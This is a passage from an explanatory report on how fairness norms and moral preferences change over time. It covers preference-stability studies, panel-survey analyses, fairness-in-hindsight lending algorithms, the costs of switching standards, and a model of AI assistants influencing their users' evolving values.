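For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often each person gave the answer they chose less often. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

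An average of 20% is higher than it may seem, because someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own majority answer in only 34% to 38% of cases, given that each pair came up between six and ten times. The measure also ignores the order of the answers. It gives the maximum score of 50% both to someone who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times, who may well have had a change of mind, and to someone who alternated between them, who probably didn't. Comparing answers within a session could help identify wavering, since few people change their principles within 22 minutes, but the measure pools those repeats with the ones from later days.

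### Unsteady answers from a steady principle

Two earlier studies by several of the same researchers had fewer people but more sessions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held ten sessions over two weeks and analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time or less when almost everybody agreed about a pair, and 10% to 15% of the time when the pair was controversial.

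Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people gave different answers to the same pair. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to give an answer that differed from their usual one. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average for the different answer and 9.1 for the usual one.

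Both teams found that people wavered most when the choice was close. To measure closeness, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each fact $F$ a weight $\beta_F$ and makes the odds of choosing a patient depend on the difference between the two patients' total scores:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{choose } A)}{\Pr(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F).$$

The weights roughly describe the person's principle. Suppose they never change. The person then chooses patient A 99% of the time if A's score is 4.6 higher than the other patient's, 88% of the time if it is 2 higher, and 50% of the time if the scores are equal. Somebody with a fixed principle could therefore depart from their usual answer 1% of the time on a clear case and 12% of the time on a harder one, which is close to what Boerstler and colleagues observed.

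They point out that some of these people may be indifferent between the two patients. Choosing A on Monday and B on Tuesday is then consistent, though the choice still matters to the patients.

A real but small change of principle is hard to detect under these conditions. If the weights shift so that A goes from 0.5 ahead to 0.5 behind, the chance of choosing A falls from 62% to 38%. That difference would reach twice its standard error only with more than 30 answers before the shift and more than 30 after it. On a clear case, a shift of the same size might lower the chance only from 99% to 97%. Close cases therefore reveal the most about a person's principle, although their answers are also the noisiest.

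### Reconsidering or getting tired

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of principle by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, though the relationship was weak (a Spearman correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect decline). Still, a constant level of noise would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so the decline suggests that some changes lasted from one session to the next.

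The level of agreement is harder to interpret, because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise even if the person answers consistently. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who applied a fixed list of rules without error. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 89% of predictions, compared with 80% for real people. More than half of the disagreement for real people could therefore come from imprecise models rather than inconsistent answers.

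Keswani and colleagues then divided participants into four types by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether their fitted models were stable.

| Answers | Models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer facts, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many facts in use throughout |
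| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many facts in use throughout, with shifting weights |

About half the participants count as unstable on each measure because the group was split at the median. The evidence of shifting weights in the last row is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the amount of shift, but it measures shift as a running total, which can only go up. That total would also rise for someone with a fixed principle and noisy answers.

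Computer models predicted some types' choices better than others'. When each person had their own model, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A single language model trained on everybody's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the personal models for all four types. Some of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, because if a person departs from their own principle in 20% of answers, a model that applied the principle exactly would still get 20% wrong. But for the 153 people, the error also grew as more comparisons passed since training, in three tests out of four, whereas departures at a steady rate would have kept it level.

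So some people probably did change how they made decisions during the study, but their choices cannot show why. Those who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by going through many cases, which psychologists call preference construction. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should generally ignore the effects of fatigue and follow a considered change, but fatigue and a considered change would leave the same record of choices.

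Asking people for their reasons could help to distinguish change from wavering. In the study, participants gave their reasons only once, at the end of the fifth session, so it could not show whether those reasons had changed. The stated reasons also didn't match the choices very well. People with the most stable answers had the widest gap between how important they said each fact was and how much it affected their choices, and they named more facts than they seemed to use. However, the difference in this gap between the types of participants was only borderline significant. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared three sets of moral questions and found that the changes in people's answers were hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons.

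Two weeks is a short time for a principle to change. The participants were also lay people deciding about imaginary patients, and doctors or people waiting for a kidney might judge more consistently. The kidney studies measure wavering in individuals and were not designed to detect a change in society's norms.

### Changes that last for years

Sociologists have followed people for much longer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which put the same questions to American adults three times over four years. They compared two accounts of how person $i$ arrives at answer $y_{it}$ in survey $t$:

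$$\text{settled disposition: } y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}, \qquad \text{active updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}.$$

In the settled account, each person has a fixed baseline $U_i$, and each disturbance $\nu_{it}$ disappears by the next survey. In the updating account, each disturbance becomes part of the person's view. If views are settled, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, but if people update, the second answer predicts it better.

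For most of the 183 questions, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did, and for about 40% of them there was no evidence of lasting change. When asked whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two surveys. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. A better estimate is 37 people, still under 2% of the sample, because the 129 already includes some people whose changes lasted. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 37 + 110 = 147 would keep the new answer.

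With only two surveys, nobody could have distinguished those 37 people from the other 220. A bank that surveys its panel every six months would need a third round to tell whether the members who switched had changed their minds for good.

A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), applied a different test to the same surveys, this time treating each panel separately. The settled account fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and the updating account in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Under the settled account, people may still give different answers every time, as long as they keep returning to the same baseline.

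Longer studies find more change, but not much more. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used panels lasting up to 36 years and detected lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) report that this change was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They argue that the two sides reached different conclusions because both had tested whether people change, not how much. Across 609 questions in five countries, they separated lasting differences between people from lasting changes within them. For the median question, changes within people accounted for 9% of the two combined. Fluctuation and error typically made up 22% to 37% of all variation in answers.

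These studies cover opinions on subjects from religion to personal finances, and views about fairness could be steadier than most. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2021) reports five studies of 19 topics, which found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral.

Kiley and Vaisey's method compares people's positions relative to one another, so it would miss a change in norms that moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, as a national debate might. The follow-up partly addresses this, since a model in which neither individuals nor the average change fitted 83% of cases acceptably. However, the surveys span only a few years in one country, and large changes in a society's norms can be much further apart than that.

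### When one generation replaces another

A norm can change even if no adult changes their mind. Suppose 2% of the adult population is replaced each year, and 40% of those who die support a rule, compared with 90% of those who come of age. Support then rises by one percentage point a year, slightly faster than support for a woman president rose in the Gallup polls.

American opinion moved towards gay marriage and legal marijuana in the same period. Kiley and Vaisey found signs that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage, while opinion on marijuana shifted mainly because younger people replaced older ones. On one question about fairness in employment, they found lasting change only among people aged 30 or under. The question was whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women because of past discrimination.

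A panel that never added new members could completely miss a change like the one on marijuana. But such a change is slow and partly predictable, because the views of today's young adults give some idea of what the average will be in 20 years. The operator may get much less warning when people of all ages update their views during a prominent public debate, as they did on gay marriage.

### How noise can look like a trend

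The opposite can happen too, with a trend in the survey and no change in anybody's views. Let $p$ be the share of people who truly support a rule, and suppose that everyone misreports their view with probability $e$. Measured support is

$$m = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p).$$

If 70% truly support the rule and 13% of answers are misreported, measured support is 64.8%. If misreporting rises to 20%, perhaps because the survey got longer or respondents lost interest, measured support falls to 62% even though nobody changed their mind. That 2.8-point drop equals about three years of change at the Gallup pace.

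A larger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 people in each survey, a drop of 2.8 points could easily be chance. With 10,000, the same drop would be about four times its standard error, and an operator testing only for chance would be confident that opinion had changed. Misreporting can also hide a real change. If true support rose to 74.7% while misreporting rose from 13% to 20%, the measured figure would stay at 64.8%.

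The operator can estimate misreporting by asking the same people the same question again after a few days. If their errors are independent, the share who give two different answers is $2e(1-e)$, which is 22.6% when $e$ is 13% and 32% when it is 20%. True support is then

$$p = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

The operator must estimate $e$ again for every survey. If it had corrected the later figure of 62% with the old rate of 13%, it would have got 66.2% and concluded that support had fallen by almost four points, a larger false trend than in the uncorrected figures. Misreporting will also look rarer than it is, because people who remember their first answer will repeat it.

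As long as supporters and opponents misreport equally often, the error pulls the result towards 50% but never past it. It can still change the outcome if the operator requires more than a simple majority. With 70% true support and 13% misreporting, measured support would be about 65%, which falls short of a two-thirds threshold.

If one side misreports its view more often than the other, the measured majority can be wrong. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, and people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. The researchers say this instability makes it hard to be sure that A was the more popular choice. Equal misreporting on both sides could not have reversed the result, and would imply true support for A of about 54%. But if only 48% of people favoured A, and they misreported 10% of the time while those who favoured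 B did so 18% of the time, the measured share for A would be 52.6%. With only 52 participants, chance could also have produced a majority that small.

The formula assumes that everyone has a definite view, which they sometimes misreport. Someone who is indifferent has no such view, so response instability is only a rough guide to $e$. An operator could offer "no preference" as an answer and count those people separately.

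### An answer, a principle or a norm

Researchers need different evidence to tell whether a person's survey answer changed, whether the person's principle changed, and whether the group's norm changed.

| What may have changed | Evidence needed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answer | The same question put to the same person twice | A difference in wording or setting |
| A person's principle | Three or more surveys, several related cases, and reasons stated each time | Close calls, indifference, fatigue |
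| The group's norm | A representative sample each time, with misreporting measured each time, or a formal decision by whoever sets the norm | A change in misreporting or in who responds |

People's principles can also change without changing the norm, if equal numbers of people switch permanently in opposite directions. And where an institution sets the norm, public opinion may not decide it. The US lending rule changed in 2026 even though most public comments opposed the change.

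Stated reasons are most useful for the middle row, provided the operator can test them. Suppose a member of the bank's panel used to accept refusals for short credit histories but objected to them in the last two surveys, explaining that young people have had no chance to build up a history. If that is now her principle, she should also object when the bank refuses a recent immigrant for a short credit history, a case the survey has never included. Her objection to the new case would be better evidence of a changed principle than another objection to the original one. If she accepts that refusal, the bank should ask what she thinks the difference is before drawing a conclusion, because she may hold a narrower principle about age.

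The bank should collect reasons in every survey, including from members whose answers stay the same. If it asked only the people who had switched, it would have no earlier reasons to compare with the new ones, and it would invite them to justify what may have been a slip. It would also miss members who give the same answer but have changed the principle behind it. For example, a member might first object to a refusal because the bank misjudged the risk, and later object because she thinks young people deserve a first loan whatever the risk.

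## What does changing the standard cost, and who bears it?

In March, the bank in the lending example lends to every applicant in group A who would repay. In April the norm changes to equal approval rates, and the bank refuses 48 of the 360 applicants in A who would repay. One of them might have a neighbour with the same income and record who got a loan four weeks earlier. She has no complaint if fairness requires consistency only within a month, because the bank applied the same norm to everyone in April. But if fairness also requires consistency between months, the bank wronged her by following the new norm.

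### Comparing people judged at different times

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, study individual fairness applied across time. Each decision is a number $x_t$ between 0 and 1, such as the size of a loan, and applicants always prefer a higher number. The applicant at time $t$ has features $c_t$, and $d$ measures how different two applicants are.

*Fairness across time* compares everybody with everybody, past and future:

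$$|x_t - x_{t'}| \le K\, d(c_t, c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t, t'.$$

Two applicants with the same features must get the same decision, however many years apart they apply. *Fairness in hindsight* looks only backwards and protects only the later applicant:

$$x_t \ge x_{t'} - K\, d(c_t, c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t' \le t.$$

An applicant may do better than similar people did before her, but not worse.

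If the bank already knows how each kind of applicant repays, neither condition lowers its long-run returns compared with ordinary individual fairness. But it can lose out if it has to learn this as it lends. Suppose a bank enters a new market and sees only each applicant's age, without knowing whether the young default more or less often than the old. It lends the first 18-year-old half the maximum amount. Under fairness across time, it must then lend every later 18-year-old exactly half too, even after it learns that it should lend them the full amount or nothing. Gupta and Kamble prove that, except in trivial cases, regret under this condition grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the bank has to learn.

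Fairness in hindsight leaves room to learn, provided the bank starts low. Their algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration (CAFE), begins with a finite list of possible models of how people repay:

1. It gives every applicant the same small loan, $\varepsilon$.
2. It keeps doing so until one model explains the repayments at least $T$ times better than each of its rivals, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds.
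3. From then on it trusts that model and uses the most profitable individually fair rule that gives everyone at least $\varepsilon$.

Nobody ever gets less than a similar person got before. The difficulty is choosing $\varepsilon$. Large first loans commit the bank to lending at least that much to bad risks forever, while tiny ones teach it little, since almost anyone can repay a tiny loan. If the information from each loan shrinks like $\varepsilon^M$, the best choice is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(M+1)}$, and regret is at most of the order of

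$$T^{M/(M+1)} \log T.$$

For a million loans, ignoring constants, the loss is about 14 when small loans are as informative as large ones ($M=0$), 14,000 when $M=1$ and 138,000 when $M=2$. No algorithm that satisfies fairness in hindsight can do much better in the worst case. Most of this loss comes from the fairness condition itself. In one of the hard cases, a bank that was free to reduce its loan sizes could make a single full-sized loan, learn everything from the result, and lose at most 1.

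The earliest applicants bear part of the burden. A good borrower who applies during the first phase gets $\varepsilon$, while an equally good borrower who applies later may get the full amount. CAFE counts as fair to the first borrower because nobody had been treated better up to that point.

### Fairness at the time of decision

Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, extend the backward-looking idea to any norm that compares what different groups receive. Whoever gets a decision today must have no grievance when she compares it with any combination of decisions made up to now. In the version they analyse, $x_{i,t}$ is the decision for group $i$ in round $t$, and the condition is

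$$x_{i,t} \ge x_{j,t'} - s(i,j) \quad \text{for all groups } i,j \text{ and all } t' \le t,$$

where $s(i,j)$ is how far group $i$ may fall behind group $j$. Because $s(i,i)=0$, no group's own decisions may ever get worse. Salem and colleagues use salaries as an illustration. If men and women in the same role must earn the same on average, women's pay in 2022 has to match men's pay in 2020, but men's pay in 2020 need not match what women earn in 2022. Average pay can therefore rise over the years and can't fall.

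Their algorithms have to find the best decisions while moving in only one direction. The method tries two nearby decisions, estimates how quickly costs are falling, and takes its next step from the lower of the two points. This shortens the step, which keeps the method from overshooting an optimum it could never return to. Near the optimum, it brings the two points closer together and takes more samples at each.

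For two groups, regret is about $\sqrt{T}$, which is also the best possible rate without the fairness condition. For $N$ groups, the proven bound is about $N^3T^{2/3}$, and $\sqrt{T}$ is conjectured to be achievable. These results need each group's cost to be a smooth, bowl-shaped function that stays the same throughout. If the costs need only have a single low point and no sudden jumps, forbidding any step back worsens the best rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/4}$. The constants also matter in short runs, where Salem and colleagues found that regret could be high. They reduced the number of samples for their tests on retail prices.

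Both papers keep the norm and the population fixed, so their guarantees don't cover norm change or data drift. Both list changing costs or benefits, a form of data drift, as an open problem.

### When the norm itself changes

Fairness across time rules out almost any norm change, since the new norm would have to produce the same decisions as the old one. Fairness in hindsight allows a change only if it can be made by treating some people better and nobody worse.

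Suppose the bank compares each applicant with earlier applicants from the same group who were equally likely to repay. Every good borrower in A has been getting a loan, so they must all continue to get one, and A's approval rate stays at 60%. To equalise the rates, the bank has to raise B's to 60% too, which requires the earlier 600-loan rule, with its 80 bad loans a month in B. With only 520 loans, no rule satisfies both the new norm and fairness in hindsight. A transplant network always faces this kind of limit, because it cannot increase the supply of kidneys to meet a new norm.

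The bank also can't undo the change. Once it has been lending to 80 of B's 240 bad risks each month, later bad risks in B are entitled to the same one-in-three chance of a loan, even if the norm returns to equal opportunity.

The earlier credit-score example shows how this ratchet works when only the norm's threshold changes. In that example, the chance of approval could rise by at most $L$ times the difference in score, and a loan to someone with score $x$ earned $x - 0.5$. Under $L=5$, the most profitable fair policy approves everyone with a score above 0.6. If the limit tightens to $L=1$ and those people must keep their certain approval, an applicant with a score of 0 gets a 40% chance. Loosening the limit is also costly, because low scorers keep the chances that the strict norm gave them.

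| Change in the limit | Profit per applicant if comparisons restart | Profit if nobody may do worse than before |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened, from $L=5$ to $L=1$ | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| Loosened, from $L=1$ to $L=5$ | 0.123 | 0.104 |

European insurers would have faced the same problem. With average claims of €600 for men and €400 for women, the new norm required one price for both. If no woman could pay more than women had paid before, that price could not exceed €400, and with equal numbers of men and women the insurer would lose €100 per customer. In reality, insurers could raise women's prices because nobody required them to match what they had charged under the old norm. Gupta and Kamble compare their condition to the way new laws apply to future cases and seldom reopen old ones. The comparison is imperfect because a new law may treat later people worse than earlier ones, which fairness in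 hindsight forbids.

An operator could therefore restart the comparisons on the day the norm changes. It can keep everything it has learned about who repays, so it doesn't need to go back to tiny loans. But the 48 good borrowers in A would then be worse off every month, without warning.

A phased change would spread that burden over time. Salem and colleagues suggest letting the permitted difference grow with the time between two decisions. Gupta and Kamble's formula can also loosen with time, but it multiplies the distance between two people, so loosening it has no effect when they are identical. Suppose a good borrower's chance of approval in A may fall by one percentage point a month. The bank then needs 14 months to reach equal approval rates at 520 loans. Over the first 13 months, the gaps in approval rates add up to about 124 percentage points, and B gets 296 fewer loans than under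 an immediate change. Applicants in B therefore wait longer for the equality they were promised so that applicants in A can avoid a sudden drop.

### Making up for earlier decisions

So far, history has only set a minimum for later decisions. It can also serve as a record of who is owed what. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that one often cannot judge a decision without knowing what came before it. In their example, two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses. One plan gives country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The other gives each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B gets nothing for the first two months.

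Whether the first plan is fair depends on when someone checks. Long-term fairness is judged only on the final totals, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness after every step. One can also check at chosen events, such as after every million doses.

Alamdari and colleagues also measure how far each party is behind the average and add this up over time. In the first plan, B is 10,000 doses behind the average after one month, 20,000 after two, 10,000 after three and level after four, for a total of 40,000 dose-months. Catching up doesn't reduce this total, and B would have to be 10,000 doses *above* the average for another four months to cancel it.

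A system can act on such debts only if it keeps a record of them. Designers can add this memory to the system's description of the current state, for example as a tally of how many loans each group has received. Standard learning methods can then treat the tally like any other part of the state, provided the fairness score is a sum over time. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when a machine with finitely many internal states could work out how each party is doing. A tally that can grow forever doesn't meet this condition, but systems rarely run long enough for that to matter.

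Their algorithm, FairQCM, learns faster by reusing experience. After each decision, it calculates what the same decision would have led to with a different tally, and learns from those imagined cases as well. They tested it on a simulated bank with four customers, two in each group. The customers' chances of repaying started at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other, then rose with each repayment and fell with each default. The bank made one loan per step for 40 steps, had to earn a 10% margin, and lost points at every step for any difference between the groups' totals. All the methods reached the margin, and FairQCM kept the totals closest. The loans changed the population while the norm stayed fixed, so this was a test under data drift.

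When the norm changes, the operator has to decide whether past decisions count under the new one. Suppose a bank followed equal opportunity for a year, approving 60% of A and 40% of B, and now wants the groups' average approval rates over two years to be equal. If it makes 520 loans a month, it must approve 44% of A and 64% of B throughout the second year. It then refuses 96 good borrowers in A every month, compared with 48 if it ignored the first year and approved 52% of each group. The groups' approval rates also differ by 20 percentage points each month, which violates the new norm if it is applied monthly.

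The money also doesn't reach the people who lost out. The applicants in B whom the bank refused last year gain nothing unless they apply again, and this year's applicants in A are worse off because of decisions that benefited others. Memory of past decisions compensates the right people when the same people or countries return repeatedly, or when those who lost out are still waiting, like the patients whose waiting times the transplant network corrected. A lender could do something similar by inviting refused applicants to reapply, but only if it had kept their details.

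Gradual forgetting is a middle option between keeping the whole tally of past allocations and erasing it. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past allocations less weight as they age, at an adjustable rate. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a shortfall counts for only 28% of its original size after a year, even if the operator does nothing to make up for it. A faster rate therefore leaves more of the loss with the people who suffered it.

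### What the operator pays

Operators also pay for change itself. They have to test new settings, recompute whatever depends on them, and explain to customers why the answer is different this month. The earlier complaint model charged a fixed price for switching a criterion on. *Beyond Binary*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, replaces the switches with dials. Each of $k$ settings lies between 0 and 1, such as the largest permitted gap between groups, and moving the settings from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ costs

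$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} |s_{t,i} - s_{t-1,i}|.$$

The system chooses its settings, sees the resulting losses from complaints, and tries to keep the sum of complaint losses and movement costs low.

A standard learning algorithm for this problem, LinUCB, recalculates the most promising settings after every round. Each noisy observation shifts its estimates a little, so the settings keep changing, and movement costs can grow in proportion to time. The paper's algorithm, Lazy Graph-LinUCB, keeps updating its estimates but changes the settings only when it has gathered enough new information. It measures information by the determinant of a matrix built from the settings tried so far, and waits until that determinant has more than doubled for at least one criterion. The doublings become rarer over time. For a single threshold with a quadratic loss curve and the paper's own starting value, the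 theorem limits the algorithm to at most 22 changes of settings in 1,000 rounds and 52 in a million. Regret, including the cost of movement, still grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$.

The researchers tested this on US census data with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The loss was the error rate plus the gap in equal opportunity between men and women, and the algorithm had to find the best cut-off for a positive prediction. Standard LinUCB and the lazy version both started at 0.2 and ended near 0.9, with average movement costs of 14.0 and 2.5. The movement cost was 1 per unit, so even the lazy version's total was about three and a half times the 0.7 needed to go directly from 0.2 to 0.9. In a simulation with ten separate criteria, updating only the criteria that had new information reduced the number of moves from 410 to 131.

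This experiment treats changing the cut-off as a burden on the operator only. If a positive prediction brought a loan, raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.9 would mean refusing people comparable to those approved earlier, which fairness in hindsight forbids. A cut-off of 0.9 probably also narrows the gap between men and women partly by turning away most of the qualified people of both sexes.

The comparator is a single fixed setting, so it incurs no penalty for moving. The guarantee for the lazy algorithm also assumes that the average loss at each setting stays the same, so it covers neither norm change nor data drift. The lazy rule would respond badly to a new norm because its determinant depends on which settings the system has tried, not on how many people complained, so even a large number of complaints cannot trigger an update. If the system settled down early and the norm changed just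 after an update in round 500, the next update might come around round 1,000, and even then half of its data would reflect the old norm. An operator who knows that the norm has changed should override the rule.

### When a change pays for itself

Suppose a new norm makes a threshold 0.1 higher the better choice. Moving costs 1 per unit, or 0.1 in all, and saves 0.002 per round. The move pays only if the norm lasts more than

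$$\frac{0.1}{0.002} = 50 \text{ rounds}.$$

If the operator expects to move back afterwards, it pays twice, and the norm has to last more than 100 rounds.

An operator who can't guess how long the norm will last can use the waiting rule from the single-criterion complaint model, which here means moving after 50 rounds.

| The new norm lasts | Never move | Move at once | Wait 50 rounds, then move |
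|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 80 rounds | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 200 rounds | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Waiting would make sense when a norm is still in dispute or the next government may reverse it. An operator doesn't have that choice under a binding legal rule, but advance notice can make the change cheaper by letting the operator combine it with other updates.

The calculation assumes that one party bears both the 0.10 and the 0.002. Usually the operator bears the cost of moving, while the people it judges bear most of the loss from not moving. If only a quarter of that loss reaches the operator, through fines and lost customers, the operator saves 0.0005 per round by moving and breaks even after 200 rounds. If it waited that long to move, it would put off a cost of 0.10 while the total loss grew to 0.40, with applicants bearing 0.30 of it.

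## Should a system follow a norm that it may also be shaping?

A bank that knows the norm has changed and can afford to adapt must still decide whether it should. A binding law mostly settles the question, but laws often leave some choice. The US lending rule of 2026, for example, allows larger gaps between groups but doesn't require them, so each lender can decide whether to keep its old standard. The legislators and regulators who write the rules face the same question without a law to settle it.

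### The argument for following

The argument for following has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fairness standard gets its authority from acceptance by the people it affects.
2. What those people accept changes over time.
3. So the standard should change when their acceptance does.

Acceptance changes, as the Gallup polls show, but an operator can misread it. Van de Poel (2022) explains in *Understanding value change* that a norm can survive even when everyone in a group privately rejects it. Each person believes that the others support the norm and would punish anyone who broke it, so everyone complies, and their compliance sustains the belief. One example is female genital cutting, which is widespread in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso even though surveys there find little support for it. A system that treated the absence of complaints about a lending rule as acceptance could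 make the same mistake.

The premise about authority is more doubtful. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) argues that policymakers who look only at whether people accept a technology can overlook ethical problems, particularly when its risks cross borders or fall on later generations. People who live elsewhere or are not yet born cannot accept or reject the technology. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects that turned used water into drinking water, and concludes that even an ideal participation strategy would not ensure that a project is ethically acceptable.

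If acceptance alone doesn't justify a change of norm, the change needs reasons. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes three sources of such reasons: new information, new experiences, and new moral problems that the old values did not address. The change to a race-free kidney formula had such a reason, because the old formula made Black patients' disease look milder than it was. That reason would have held even if most people had been content with the old formula.

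Majorities can also turn against minorities. Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants are single parents, and the bank asks all applicants whether it may refuse single parents who would repay. If 75% of the others say yes and 10% of the single parents do, the practice has 62% support. Counting only the people whom a practice harms would give the right answer here, but it would also let any group veto a change that harms it. In the lending example, the good borrowers in group A who lose their loans could block demographic parity. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) therefore treat combining people's values as a moral and political problem, not merely one of optimisation. Organised groups can also make a practice look more accepted than it is, though less easily in a randomly chosen panel.

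Defenders of following the changing norm can reasonably reply that freezing a standard imposes the values of whoever chose it on people who never agreed to them. Tzeng and Dignum warn that a static objective can oversimplify complex ethical questions and fail when circumstances change. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that fitting AI systems to human values is an ongoing process in which designers have to balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

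But a system that follows opinion also reflects its designers' values, since someone has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how large a majority is enough. The people who call a majority's norm unjust may also be wrong. Perhaps the most defensible version of the argument treats acceptance as evidence. If well-informed people widely accept a norm, including those who do badly under it, that is some reason to think it sound, and an operator should usually follow it. Strong reasons against the norm can outweigh that evidence, and the evidence is weaker if the system helped to produce the acceptance.

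### A model of users who learn from their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when people's values and AI systems influence each other. Everyone in the model has a personal AI assistant. Three quantities change over time, each of them a point in a space of possible values:

- $V$ is what the user values.
- $M$ is the assistant's model of what the user values.
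- $E$ is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in current conditions.

The assistant moves its model a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's values at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t).$$

The assistant and the environment both pull on the user:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, and $w$ is how quickly people learn from experience. (The full model adds random changes and a pull towards the average of the user's neighbours. This pull doesn't affect the population's average if everyone has the same environment.) Because $M$ is built from the user's past values, the assistant pulls users back towards what they used to think.

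Suppose the environment moves a distance $v$ at each step, always in the same direction. Eventually the user and the assistant move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. To move by $v$, the assistant must be $v/\lambda$ behind the user, since it covers a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap per step. If the user is a distance $L$ behind the environment, the environment pulls the user forward by $wL$ and the assistant pulls back by $\alpha v/\lambda$. The difference must equal $v$, so

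$$wL - \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} = v, \qquad L = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the paper's default settings, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the user lags the environment by 40 times the drift per step, and the assistant lags it by 50 times. Without the assistant's influence, the user would lag by only 20 times the drift per step.

The delay comes from the assistant's influence combined with its outdated model of the user. If the assistant updated its model completely at every step ($\lambda = 1$), the user's lag would be 22 instead of 40. Users would have trouble noticing the delay, because the distance between them and their assistant is $v/\lambda$ however strong the influence is, so an assistant that holds its user back a long way looks as well matched as one with no influence.

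The doubling from 20 to 40 also depends on the environment moving steadily in one direction. In the paper's simulations of gradual change, the environment instead takes fixed-size steps in random directions and often turns back. The same equations then give a typical lag of about 4.3 steps with influence and 3.2 without, ignoring users' own random changes. This kind of assistant therefore does the most harm when values move steadily one way, as they did in the Gallup polls.

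### Sudden changes

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated abrupt shifts in the environment. They measured utility, which depends on how well the values of users and their assistants fit the environment. In one set of runs, they shifted the environment by 0.8 units and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the stronger the influence was, and became much slower when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

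In another experiment, the environment jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of a 150-step run. A population with an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with an influence of 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still matched their outdated values.

The paper describes the second population as trapped, but it also proves that any gap left by a single jump eventually closes. The equations show how long that takes with the default learning rates:

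| Influence | User's lag under steady drift | Steps to close half the gap after a jump | Gap left after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 37% |

### When users' values feed back into the norm

So far the environment has moved independently of what people think. In an extension of the model, institutions also adjust to the average person's values, at a rate $\kappa$, and this pulls the environment back towards the population. If outside forces alone would move the environment by $v$ per step, it now moves by only

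$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

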